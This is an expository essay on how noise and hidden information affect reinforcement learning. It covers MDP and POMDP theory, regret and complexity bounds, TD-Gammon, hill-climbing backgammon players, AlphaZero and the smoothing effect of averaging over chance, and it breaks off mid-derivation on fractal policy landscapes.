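# Why stochastic and partially observable environments sometimes ease machine learning

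## Noise, hidden information and why they should make learning harder

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its environment may be predictable and fully visible, like a chessboard. It may also be stochastic, meaning that the same action in the same situation can lead to different outcomes, or partially observable, meaning that the agent's observation does not reveal the whole situation. Intuition and a good deal of theory suggest that both properties should make learning harder, but some of the field's results point the other way. TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, came close to the best human players in the 1990s, about twenty years before self-taught programs reached that level in chess and Go. Robots that learn in simulators with randomized physics often perform better on real hardware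 than robots that learn in a single fixed simulator.

### A game with ten counters

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. For a learning agent, the *state* is the number of counters left when its turn comes, the *actions* are taking one and taking two, and the *reward* is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has observed, such as "always take one". The *value function* of a policy gives the expected future reward from each state if the agent follows that policy. Against a perfect opponent, the best attainable value jumps between 0 and 1 as the pile shrinks. It is 0 when the number of counters is a multiple of three, because every move leaves the opponent a winning reply, and 1 otherwise, because the agent can leave the opponent a multiple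 of three.

An agent that starts with no knowledge of the game has to discover this by playing. If it wins its first game by always taking one, and sticks to that, it never learns what taking two would have done. So it needs *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. It can practice against a copy of itself. This *self-play* provides as many games as needed against an equally strong opponent, but only covers positions that the two copies reach. *Generalization* is performance in situations that the agent did not meet in training. A table of correct moves for piles of up to ten does not cover a pile of seventeen, but an agent that has learned the rule about multiples of three takes two and wins.

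### Two formal models

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, define the version with episodes of fixed length, an episode being one complete run of the task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution of rewards for each state and action, and a number of steps $H$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. The value of state $s$ at step $h$ under policy $\pi$ is the expected sum of the rewards still to come:

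$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t \;\Big|\; s_h=s\Big)$$

In a deterministic environment, $P$ puts all its probability on a single next state.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, runs in the same way but withholds the state from the agent. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to Åström's work of 1965. The agent receives an observation $o$, which the state produces with probability $O(o \mid s)$, and several states may produce the same one. A policy with memory, which uses the history of observations and actions, can therefore beat a policy that uses only the latest observation. An ideal agent condenses its history into a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state, and after each action $a$ and new observation $o'$ it computes

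$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o' \mid s')\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Suppose the agent tries to take one counter from a pile of seven but takes two by mistake one time in five. Before looking, it should assign a probability of 80% to six counters remaining and 20% to five. It then gets a glimpse that suggests five, and a glimpse gives the right count three times in four. The weights become 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for six and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for five, so the probability of six falls to 0.20 / 0.35, or about 57%.

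*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) lists noisy readings of the state and blocked views among the common forms of partial observability. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a set of Atari video games with adjustable noise, make a distinction that matters more for learning, between information that is hard to extract and information that is missing. An ordinary Atari screen holds nearly all the relevant information, and the agent only has to learn to extract it from pixels. If the ball is invisible in part of the screen, the agent can't locate it there from the pixels and has to track it from memory.

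Noise and hidden information are closer relatives than they look. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the transition probabilities from a deterministic function that takes noise as an extra input. On that reading a die roll is a fact about the world that the agent cannot see until it has acted. The resemblance runs the other way too. To a player who cannot see the pile, taking one counter sometimes wins and sometimes loses, although nothing in the game is random. Barsainyan and colleagues split the variance of what follows an observation into those two parts:

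$$\mathrm{Var}(s' \mid o,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big(\mathrm{Var}(s' \mid s,a)\big)+\mathrm{Var}_{s}\big(\mathbb{E}(s' \mid s,a)\big)$$

The first term is the randomness that would remain even if the agent saw everything. The second is the agent's uncertainty about which state it is in.

### Where randomness enters

"Noise" covers several different changes to a task, and results about one of them often fail to carry over to another.

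| Source of randomness | What changes formally | In the counter game |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | $s'$ varies for the same $s$ and $a$ | After each move, a coin toss decides whether a counter goes back on the pile |
| Executed actions | The environment carries out $\tilde a$, drawn from $C(\tilde a \mid a)$, in place of $a$ | The hand slips and takes two instead of one |
| Observations | The policy receives $s+\epsilon$ | The player miscounts |
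| Rewards | The agent receives $r+\epsilon$ | The scorer sometimes records the wrong winner |
| Starting states | $s_0$ varies between episodes | The pile starts anywhere from eight to fifteen |
| Simulator parameters | $P$ itself varies between episodes | Some evenings the hand slips often, on others hardly ever |

Everything in the table is *environment noise*, randomness in the world that the agent cannot switch off. *Policy noise* is randomness in the agent's own choices, which it can reduce or remove. Many agents explore by choosing a random action some fraction of the time. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) also describes methods that randomly perturb the policy's parameters. To an observer, a slip of the hand and a deliberate experiment look identical, since in both cases the player took two when one was better. But they call for different policies. A player whose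 hand will keep slipping should prefer positions in which a slip does little damage, while a player who is only experimenting can stop once training is over.

Some kinds of noise change which policy is best, while others only obscure it. Reward noise that averages to zero does not change any policy's expected reward, so the best policy stays the same but takes longer to find. Slips can change the best policy, and so can random simulator parameters. These parameters act as hidden state that stays fixed for an episode, so a player with a memory can estimate from the first few moves how slippery the environment is, for example, and adjust. Random starting states are the mildest case. Flageat and colleagues remark that they do not impair learning and often help it by adding exploration.

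### What chance costs

That rule is based on the need to repeat observations when chance is involved. Without chance, the same outcome would recur every time, as Kuang, Leung and Sung (2019) observe in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning*. When two fixed, deterministic policies play the plain counter game, one game settles which wins from that start, and a second would be identical. Once hands can slip, each game is a sample from an unknown win rate. After $n$ games, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and a 95% interval reaches about two standard errors to either side. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points therefore takes about 400 games, and to within 1 point about 10,000. A learner must repeatedly compare policies whose win rates often differ by less than a point.

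Noise also raises the worst-case regret over a whole course of learning. Regret is the total reward that an agent forgoes, over all its episodes, by not following the best policy from the start. For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, Zhou and colleagues give the best possible worst-case regret as on the order of $SA$ when the environment is deterministic and $\sqrt{SAK}$ over $K$ episodes when it is stochastic. With 100 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants, the deterministic bound is 400 however long the agent plays. The stochastic bound is 20,000 after a million episodes and keeps growing. Zhou and colleagues also built an algorithm whose regret bound shrinks as the environment's variance falls, so a slightly noisy environment need not cause as much regret as a very noisy one.

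Experiments mostly support this expectation. Barsainyan and colleagues trained two algorithms, DreamerV3 and STORM, on four Atari games for 100,000 steps each. Both algorithms learn a predictive model of the game and use it to improve their play. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out blocks, the researchers gave each block a 25% chance of surviving a hit, and scores fell to 15% of the baseline. The points lost on surviving blocks should account for a drop of only about a quarter, so most of the decline had another cause. A test in another game, BankHeist, suggests that the models failed to learn the randomness. Random jumps between cities raised the true variance of what happened next by about 300 on the researchers' scale, but the variance that the two models predicted rose by less than 0.02, so they were still predicting a nearly deterministic game. With three training runs per condition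 and a wide spread between runs, the exact percentages are unreliable, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a fall to 15%.

### What hidden information costs

In theory, hidden information makes planning harder than noise does, even for an agent that knows the rules perfectly. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that planning in a deterministic MDP is quick and that many processors can share the work. Planning in a stochastic MDP still takes only polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, but the work most likely can't be shared in the same way. With partially observed states, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. That class contains all of NP, and nobody knows a fast general method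 for it. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the exact solution "wildly intractable". The difficulty is that a plan has to cover every history of observations that might occur, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Having to learn the rules at the same time adds a second source of exponential difficulty. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) proves this with a construction that works like a combination lock. At each of $H$ steps the agent picks one of $K$ actions. One secret sequence keeps it on a good path, and a single wrong choice moves it to a bad path for the rest of the episode. The observations show only the step number, so the two paths look the same. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2+\epsilon$ if the whole sequence was correct, and with probability $1/2$ otherwise.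 Because only this final reward distinguishes the correct sequence from the others, the agent has to test the $K^H$ sequences separately, and needs on the order of $K^H/\epsilon^2$ episodes to find the correct one.

With four actions, ten steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences. Using the constant from the proof, no algorithm can find the right one with a probability above two-thirds in fewer than about 1.46 million episodes. If the agent can see which path it is on, it can work out the sequence one step at a time, with at most four tries per step, and reach the last choice within a few dozen episodes. It might need a couple of thousand more to find the final action that is rewarded 60% of the time instead of 50%. The transitions are deterministic in both versions. Hiding the path causes nearly all of the added difficulty, and the noisy final reward multiplies the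 number of episodes needed.

These are worst cases, and the lock is about as unhelpful as an environment can be. Later theory identifies classes of partially observable problems that an agent can learn efficiently. Still, the worst cases rule out any general claim that hiding information makes learning easy.

### What an ideal agent cannot lose by looking

Two older theorems narrow down where a benefit could come from. The first is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good. In a paper of 1967, as Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts, Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it; Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had reached similar arguments decades earlier. If $EU(a \mid e)$ is the expected utility of act $a$ after evidence $e$, the theorem is the inequality

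$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e)$$

An agent that looks before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one that chooses blind, because it can still pick the act it would have picked blind. Suppose a cloth covers a pile of either four or five counters, equally likely, and the opponent is perfect. The winning move is to take one counter from four or two from five, so a blind player wins half the time whatever it does, while a player who lifts the cloth always wins. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain.

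*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one source of information as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any pattern of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second source is a randomly degraded copy of the first, and proved the converse for cases with only two possible states of the world. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the equivalence in its general modern form. Intuitively, a player with a clear view can always blur it by tossing coins. If a glimpse under the cloth is right three times in four, a player relying on it wins 75% of the time. A player with a clear view could imitate that result but has no reason to.

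The same reasoning applies to noise in the agent's actions, since an agent without such noise can still choose to act at random sometimes. It does not apply to random transitions, which can change the task into one where higher scores are possible. A player facing three counters and a perfect opponent will lose the ordinary game, but might win if a coin toss can change the number of counters. A higher score in the noisy game therefore doesn't show whether learning became easier.

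Good's and Blackwell's results assume an agent that reasons perfectly, gives up nothing to obtain information and faces an environment that does not react to being observed. If noise or hidden information helps, one of these assumptions must have failed. Often the learner falls short of the ideal because its data are finite, it explores badly, or it uses capacity on irrelevant details. When Barsainyan and colleagues hid the score and the clock in the game Boxing, DreamerV3's average rose from 84.2 to 86.9. An ideal agent would have ignored the clock without needing it hidden. The gain is small for three training runs, so it is better as an illustration than as proof. Noise or hidden information can also help when there are other players, because an opponent who knows what the agent has seen may play differently. The training environment may also differ from the one in which people use the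 agent, so that the best policy for the first is a poor policy for the second.

### Four meanings of "easier"

Claims that noise makes a problem easier also use "easier" in different senses. One is that the agent needs fewer samples to reach a given level of play. In this sense, the 400 games and the combination lock are evidence that noise and hidden information make learning harder.

Another is that the agent ends up with a better score. Such comparisons need care because the noisy and clean versions are different games. In Gopher, a game about defending a garden, DreamerV3 averaged 11,334 under one kind of added randomness, but the spread across runs was larger than the average. Barsainyan and colleagues attributed this to a quirk in how their modification cancelled rewards. In BankHeist, with the city blocks hidden in three-quarters of the frames, DreamerV3 scored about 850 and STORM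 scored 43. DreamerV3 had learned to stay near the city gates and hop between cities, which avoided most of the difficulty.

"Easier" can also mean that the function the agent has to represent is simpler. The best values in the counter game run 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 as the pile grows. An approximator that gives similar values to piles of similar size will fit that pattern badly, and would fit a gentle slope better. But even a simple function may take many games to estimate if each game is noisy.

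The last meaning is better transfer, where the agent does well in an environment other than the one it trained in. Every agent faces the same test environment, so the comparison is fairer than one between scores in different games. It can also change which agent ranks higher. An agent that trains with slips may need far more games than one that trains without them, and win fewer of its training games, but still do better when both play with slips.

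## Backgammon and the argument from dice

The argument that chance helps learning rests largely on backgammon. Two players roll dice to move fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, and the first to remove all fifteen wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker, called a blot, sends it back to the start. Winning before the opponent has removed any checkers is called a gammon and counts double. Two dice give 21 different rolls, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves on average, so a program has several hundred continuations to consider for each turn it looks ahead, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Deep search was impractical in the 1990s, so programs had to judge positions with little lookahead.

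### How TD-Gammon learned

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained a neural network to make those judgments. This work at IBM led to TD-Gammon. The network's 198 inputs described only the raw board: how many checkers of each color stood on each point, how many were off the board or waiting to re-enter, and whose turn it was. The inputs fed a layer of up to 40 hidden units, which fed outputs that estimated each side's chances of a plain win and of a gammon. After each roll, the program scored the position each legal move would produce and played the move with the best score.

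The training method was temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by means of the next one. If $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at position $t$ and $w$ stands for its weights, the weights change after each move by

$$\Delta w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction to shift the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.1, and $\lambda$, which controls how far back a correction reaches, was 0.7. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning falls from 60% to 50% from one position to the next. The update then lowers the estimate for the earlier position, and also lowers the estimates for the positions before it, at 70% strength, then 49%, and so on. For the last position, the actual result replaces the next prediction. That result is the only outside information in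 the process, and over many games it comes to affect the estimates for positions closer and closer to the opening.

The same network chose the moves for both sides and always took the move with the highest score, so its games varied only because of the dice and the gradual change in its weights. The first games, played with random weights, lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, whereas human games usually take 50 to 60. Within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit blots and to avoid leaving its own. The 40-unit version trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. It then won 66.2% of its games against Sun Microsystems' Gammontool and tied with Neurogammon, an earlier program of Tesauro's that had learned from expert games and won a computer championship in 1989.

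That was a strong intermediate level. The versions that came close to the best humans also had hand-designed inputs that expressed expert concepts, and the later ones searched a little way ahead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports their net losses against leading players: 13 points over 51 games for version 1.0, 7 over 38 for version 2.0, and 1 over 40 for version 2.1. Forty games determine even a simple win rate only to within about 16 percentage points, so the last result is weak evidence by itself. The experts' analyses are better evidence. Kit Woolsey, then one of the top players in the world, studied dozens of the program's games, using a computer to play out the difficult positions thousands of times, and concluded that TD-Gammon's positional judgment was far better than his own.

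It took much longer to establish how far self-play could go without the expert inputs. Strehl (2026), in *PureTD*, trained larger networks purely by self-play, with no expert features, and came near the strength of the best current programs without any look-ahead. The dice do not guarantee such progress. According to Strehl, three other recent backgammon programs were also first trained by self-play, but stalled well below the level they later reached by learning from an existing program.

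### Three claims for the dice

In 1992, Tesauro considered the dice a handicap. He thought the noisy final result would probably make backgammon harder to learn than checkers. Noise from move to move was also a problem, because temporal-difference learning relies on the next prediction being better than the current one. Suppose White wins half the time from some position, but a good roll raises the chance to 70% and a bad one lowers it to 30%. The right estimate is 50%, but after a single roll the network's estimate shifts toward 70% or 30%. By 1995, after seeing the results, Tesauro thought the dice had helped in three ways.

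One reason the dice may help is that they take the game into positions neither player would have steered toward, so the network trains on more of the game. In a deterministic game, a program that always plays the move it rates highest against itself repeats the same game until its weights change. It can settle on a terrible strategy that works against itself in the few positions it meets, and Tesauro cites such failures in checkers and Go. Strehl's experience with backgammon fits this account, since explicit exploration brought little benefit when the dice and the changing network already supplied variation. The wider search may also have helped TD-Gammon improve on human practice. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a single checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope that the opponent will not hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favored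 a different move, and within a few years slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments. Self-play may have contributed more to this change than the dice, since it left the program free of human habits.

Dice also help games to end. A game without a result gives the network nothing to learn from, and in a deterministic game two untrained players might move their pieces back and forth forever. Backgammon games always finish, usually within several thousand moves even when both sides play at random. Tesauro attributes this partly to the dice and partly to the fact that checkers move only forward unless an opponent hits them. Of the three benefits, ensuring that games end is the easiest to obtain by other means. Go forbids recreating an earlier position, an Othello board fills up after about sixty moves, and a programmer can cut off a chess game at a fixed length and score it as a draw.

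The remaining claim is that dice should make the function the network has to learn easier to fit, which Tesauro presumed but did not measure. With dice, the value of a position under perfect play is an expected result, and moving one checker by one point changes it only slightly. A chess position under perfect play is won, drawn or lost, and moving one pawn by one square can switch it from one to another, much as removing one counter does in the counter game.

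The handicap described in 1992 is still there, but a programmer who knows the odds can remove much of it. Each of the six doubles has a probability of 1/36, and each of the other fifteen rolls has a probability of 1/18. The training target can therefore average over every roll instead of using the one that occurred:

$$V(x)=\sum_{d} P(d)\,\max_{a} V(x_{d,a})$$

Here $x$ is a position before the roll, and $x_{d,a}$ is the position after roll $d$ and move $a$, with values from the point of view of the player about to roll. Tesauro suggested this kind of average in 1992, and Strehl used it to refine the trained networks. Averaging removes only the noise that the dice add to each target. The training games still follow random rolls, so they remain varied, and the function stays as smooth as before. An agent can't compute this average if it doesn't know the odds of its environment.

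### Two explanations without dice

TD-Gammon played well even though its estimates of the winning chances were typically off by about 10 percentage points, while the best move often beats the alternatives by a point or less. Tesauro's explanation is that the errors cancel when the program compares moves. All the candidate moves start from the same position and lead to similar boards, so the network's estimates for them are off by about the same amount and still rank them correctly. In Tesauro's numerical example, two moves win 84.6% and 84.0% of the time. A network that estimates 84.2% and 84.3% is much more accurate than one that estimates 71.9% and 62.1%, but only the second network picks the right move.

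The other explanation is that the network learned simple things first. The early concepts it learned, such as "blots are bad", were linear, meaning that a feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever else is on the board. In backgammon, a linear function of the raw board plays better than a typical human beginner. The network could then learn the exceptions, such as that a point useful for blocking early in the game becomes a liability once the other checkers are home. Tesauro guessed that the same start would help less in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it.

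Neither explanation involves chance directly, but the first may depend on it. The errors cancel only if similar boards have similar values. If one of two similar moves wins and the other loses, a network that scores them alike is badly wrong about at least one and may rank the losing move higher. The cancelling therefore requires some of the smoothness that the dice are supposed to provide.

### A cruder learner on the same game

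In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much Tesauro's learning method mattered by replacing it with hill-climbing, one of the simplest search methods, which uses no outcome predictions, gradients or temporal differences. Their first champion was a network similar to Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all set to zero. They repeatedly added random noise to the champion's weights to create a challenger, then had the two play a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the challenger's.

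Dice made it harder for this method to pick out better players. In an early version, a winning challenger replaced the champion outright, and progress soon stalled because novices with lucky rolls kept displacing better players. With independent rolls, a challenger exactly as good as the champion wins at least three games out of four 31% of the time. Pollack and Blair therefore ran the games in pairs, with the same sequence of rolls and the sides reversed, so that two identical players would always split a pair. As training went on, they also raised the requirement from three wins in four to five in six and then seven in eight. The 5% step limited the damage when a lucky challenger still won.

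After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best player Pollack and Blair evolved won about 45%. Success depended on when they raised the requirement for challengers. When they repeated the run ten times with the same fixed timetable, only one player was competitive. When they raised the requirement only after challengers had begun to succeed more than 15% of the time, all ten players were competitive. They judged their results similar to Tesauro's from 1992 and attributed the success mainly to self-play and the dynamics of backgammon.

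Pollack and Blair used "dynamics" to cover both randomness and how long a losing player can still recover. In backgammon, a single roll can reverse the position until late in the game. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead in property tends to grow until the other players have no hope. To measure this in backgammon, Pollack and Blair had their final network play itself, collected 100 positions at each stage of the game and played each one out with 200 different sequences of rolls. As long as the two sides' checkers could still hit or block each other, the chance of winning mostly stayed between 15% and 85%, so the next move could still affect the result in almost every position. Information theory gives a rough idea of how much this helps. The result of a game carries one bit of information if both sides have an even chance of winning, 0.61 bits if one side has a 15% chance, and only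 0.08 bits if one side has a 1% chance.

In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Pollack and Blair trained players against a fixed opponent instead of the current champion. Learning against a weak opponent was fast at first and slowed once the learner was winning most games, while learning against a strong one was very slow until the learner began to win a reasonable share. Self-play kept the odds near even throughout and did better than any of the fixed opponents. Pollack and Blair also thought that backgammon discourages two copies of a program from colluding by settling for easy draws or taking turns throwing games. The game has no draws, and a bad early move rarely gives the opponent an easy win.

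Reversibility is a plausible requirement, but the evidence for it is indirect. Pollack and Blair did not train a player on Monopoly, or on a version of backgammon in which early leads are harder to overturn. Their figures come from a mediocre player's games, and they acknowledged that reversals might be rarer between stronger players.

Tesauro replied in the same issue of *Machine Learning* with *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), which tested the 1992 networks against PUBEVAL over 10,000 games each. The network with 20 hidden units, the closest match to the hill-climbing network, won 55.7%, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. Tesauro estimated that the gap between 40–45% and 56% is worth 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average human player and a world-class one.

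Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a linear function. PUBEVAL uses linear functions of the raw board, so a method that fails to match it has probably not found anything more complex. When Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the best player won 41% of its games against PUBEVAL. When progress stopped, its weights were still so small that the hidden units behaved almost linearly.

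These figures refute the claim that the two programs had similar skill, and with it the conclusion that temporal-difference learning was a minor factor. Blind mutation and a handful of games per step can still produce a reasonable backgammon player from nothing, which Tesauro also found surprising. This fits the idea that the linear part of backgammon is easy to learn and adds a lot of playing strength. But both programs trained with dice throughout, so comparing them can't show what the dice contributed.

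### Games without dice

Deterministic games are a better test, though an imperfect one because they differ from backgammon in many other ways. Tesauro predicted that self-play in such games would need an outside source of noise, such as random starting positions or some randomness in choosing moves.

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, added noise of the second kind. They pointed out that, in theory, self-play should correct bad habits by itself, since the copy playing White can learn to exploit the habits of the copy playing Black. In practice they did not rely on this. Their program chose moves at random, favoring those the network rated more highly, and the randomness decreased during training. On a small 9×9 board, a plain network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public program. They then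 designed a network that applied the same pattern detectors all over the board, treated the two colors as mirror images, and predicted the fate of every point instead of only the final margin. This version reached the same level by self-play in 3,000 games.

A similar pattern appears in Othello. In *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello*, Leouski and Utgoff (1996) had their program's search adopt each new best move it found with a probability of only 0.9. They trained three networks by self-play for about 15,000 games each. The plainest lost more than 60% of its games against Wystan, a conventional program, while the most elaborate won more than 75%. The two networks had about the same number of connections, but the more elaborate one was designed around the symmetry of the board and the phases of the game.

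In Go and Othello, the noise may have prevented the collapse that Tesauro feared, but it did not make learning fast or play strong. Training used noisy self-play in every case, yet changing the network cut the number of Go games needed by a factor of about 200 and turned a losing Othello player into a winning one. If backgammon was easier than Go for a plain network, varied positions are probably not the only reason.

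Chess provides a case of self-play without added noise. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver started a program with sensible piece values and no other positional knowledge. It learned by temporal differences while playing people and programs on an internet server, and in three days and 308 games its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a human master. Another copy with the same starting values played 600 games against itself, then scored only 11% against the version trained online. Baxter and colleagues attribute this partly to determinism, since a deterministic program playing itself produces many nearly identical games.

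But that comparison changed several things at once. The online version played opponents who exposed its mistakes and tended to get stronger as it did. And 600 games is very few for self-play; TD-Gammon played hundreds of thousands. The experiment also lacked a version that played itself with some random moves. Baxter and colleagues mention that Beal and Smith tried this in chess at about the same time, and that their program learned sensible piece values within 2,000 games. Learning piece values is much easier than learning to play like a master, though.

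Dice may also have made "human level" an easier target in backgammon. A person planning several moves ahead has to consider every possible roll along the way. Baxter and colleagues suggest that TD-Gammon could do without deep search partly because its human opponents did not search deeply either. Deeper search does improve play in backgammon, however. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver found in *TDLeaf(lambda)* that one extra step of search gained another backgammon network 0.25 points per game. In chess, a program without deep search falls into traps that a human expert can calculate. Some of the twenty-year gap between TD-Gammon and its counterparts in chess and Go may therefore reflect the standard of comparison more than the difficulty of learning.

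DeepMind's AlphaZero showed that self-play can master games without dice. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training it separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play with only the rules. One network estimates the expected result of a position and a probability for each move, and a tree search uses both to choose the next move. For chess, it trained for nine hours on 44 million games generated by 5,000 specialized processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 28 and drew the other 72. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90 and lost 8.

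AlphaZero's training added noise in two places. The program chose each move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. At the start of each search, it also mixed random probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, into the network's move probabilities, so that the search would sometimes examine moves the network had dismissed. The distribution's parameter was 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, smaller for games with more legal moves. In matches, AlphaZero always played the move its search had visited most, whereas backgammon involves dice in matches as well as in training.

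AlphaZero shows that self-play can reach a superhuman level without dice. It is less clear whether added noise is necessary, because Silver and colleagues did not report a run without it. Tree search may not be essential either. Strehl cites work from 2026 in which Boige and colleagues found that a simpler form of value learning by self-play, without tree search, was competitive with AlphaZero's kind of training on several deterministic board games. It is harder to say whether dice reduce the amount of training a program needs, because none of these experiments compared the same program on the same game with and without dice. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess and TD-Gammon on 200,000 of backgammon, but the programs also differed in their networks and the level they reached, and the games differ in more than dice.

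Programmers can supply two of the three benefits Tesauro claimed for dice, variety and termination, in other ways. Random moves produced varied games in Go and Othello, and Silver and colleagues ended overlong chess and shogi games as draws. Smoothness is harder to replace because the rules of chess determine which positions are won under perfect play. But AlphaZero's network did not have to learn the results of perfect play. It was trained to predict the results of its own partly random games, and the average of such results can take any value between a certain loss and a certain win. AlphaZero's search also averages the network's estimates over many positions. Silver and colleagues argue that errors tend to cancel in that average, whereas conventional chess search carries the largest errors up to the move being chosen.

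## How averaging over chance smooths what must be learned

Tesauro presumed that dice make the value of a backgammon position easier for a network to fit. Chance can have a similar effect in a simpler problem, where an agent picks a number $x$ and receives a reward of 1 if $x$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Without chance, numbers slightly above or below $x=-0.3$ also earn a reward of 0, so the agent can't learn which way to move by trying small changes.

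Now let Gaussian noise $w$, with standard deviation $s$, shift the number before the payoff. The agent wins whenever $x+w\ge 0$, so its expected payoff is

$$F(x)=P(w\ge -x)=\Phi(x/s)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The slope of this curve is

$$F'(x)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}$$

The slope is greatest at the old edge, where it equals about $0.4/s$. With $s=0.5$, the agent wins 27% of the time at $-0.3$ and 34% at $-0.2$, so it can learn that larger numbers are better. Each attempt still gives a reward of either 0 or 1, so the agent needs about 350 attempts at each point to tell 27% from 34%. With $s=0.1$, the agent at $-0.3$ wins only about once in 740 attempts, and the curve there is still nearly flat.

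Other kinds of randomness smooth the jump less. Shifting $x$ by 0.5 in a direction chosen by a fair coin splits the jump into two jumps of half the height, and using a fair die to choose among six different shifts splits it into six smaller jumps. Reward noise that averages to zero leaves the jump unchanged.

### Fine detail disappears first

A more complicated payoff is a sum of waves, and averaging shrinks short waves much more than long ones. Take the wave $\sin(kx)$, where a larger frequency $k$ means more closely spaced crests. Its average under the noise is

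$$\mathbb{E}\big(\sin(k(x+w))\big)=\sin(kx)\,\mathbb{E}(\cos kw)+\cos(kx)\,\mathbb{E}(\sin kw)$$

The last term is zero because $w$ is as likely to be positive as negative. So the wave keeps its shape and shrinks by the factor $c(k)=\mathbb{E}(\cos kw)$. Differentiating gives $c'(k)=-\mathbb{E}(w\sin kw)$. For Gaussian noise, integration by parts turns $\mathbb{E}(w\,g(w))$ into $s^2\,\mathbb{E}(g'(w))$ for any well-behaved function $g$, and therefore

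$$c'(k)=-ks^2\,c(k),\qquad c(0)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c(k)=e^{-k^2s^2/2}$$

Averaging preserves the broad trend in a payoff but almost eliminates the fine variation. With $s=0.1$, a wave of frequency 1 keeps 99.5% of its height, a wave of frequency 10 keeps 61%, and a wave of frequency 50 keeps less than four millionths.

### Fractal landscapes in chaotic control

The expected return, plotted against the parameters of the policy, forms the *landscape* that a learner has to climb. In some control problems, this landscape is rough at every scale. In a chaotic system, such as a pendulum with two joints, tiny differences between two runs grow exponentially, and *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) works out how this affects the landscape.

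In tasks without a fixed end, a reward $t$ steps ahead is usually multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose the gap between two runs doubles at every step until the runs have nothing in common. Halving the initial gap delays that moment by only one step. With $\gamma=0.99$, a one-step delay makes the later rewards count 1% less, so the difference in value between the two runs can shrink by as little as 1%. On a smooth curve, by contrast, halving the distance between two nearby points roughly halves their difference in height.

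In general, if gaps grow like $e^{\lambda t}$, the growth rate $\lambda$ (the Lyapunov exponent) competes with the discounting. When $\lambda$ exceeds $-\ln\gamma$, Wang and colleagues can guarantee only that

$$|V(s')-V(s)|\le C\,|s'-s|^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}<1$$

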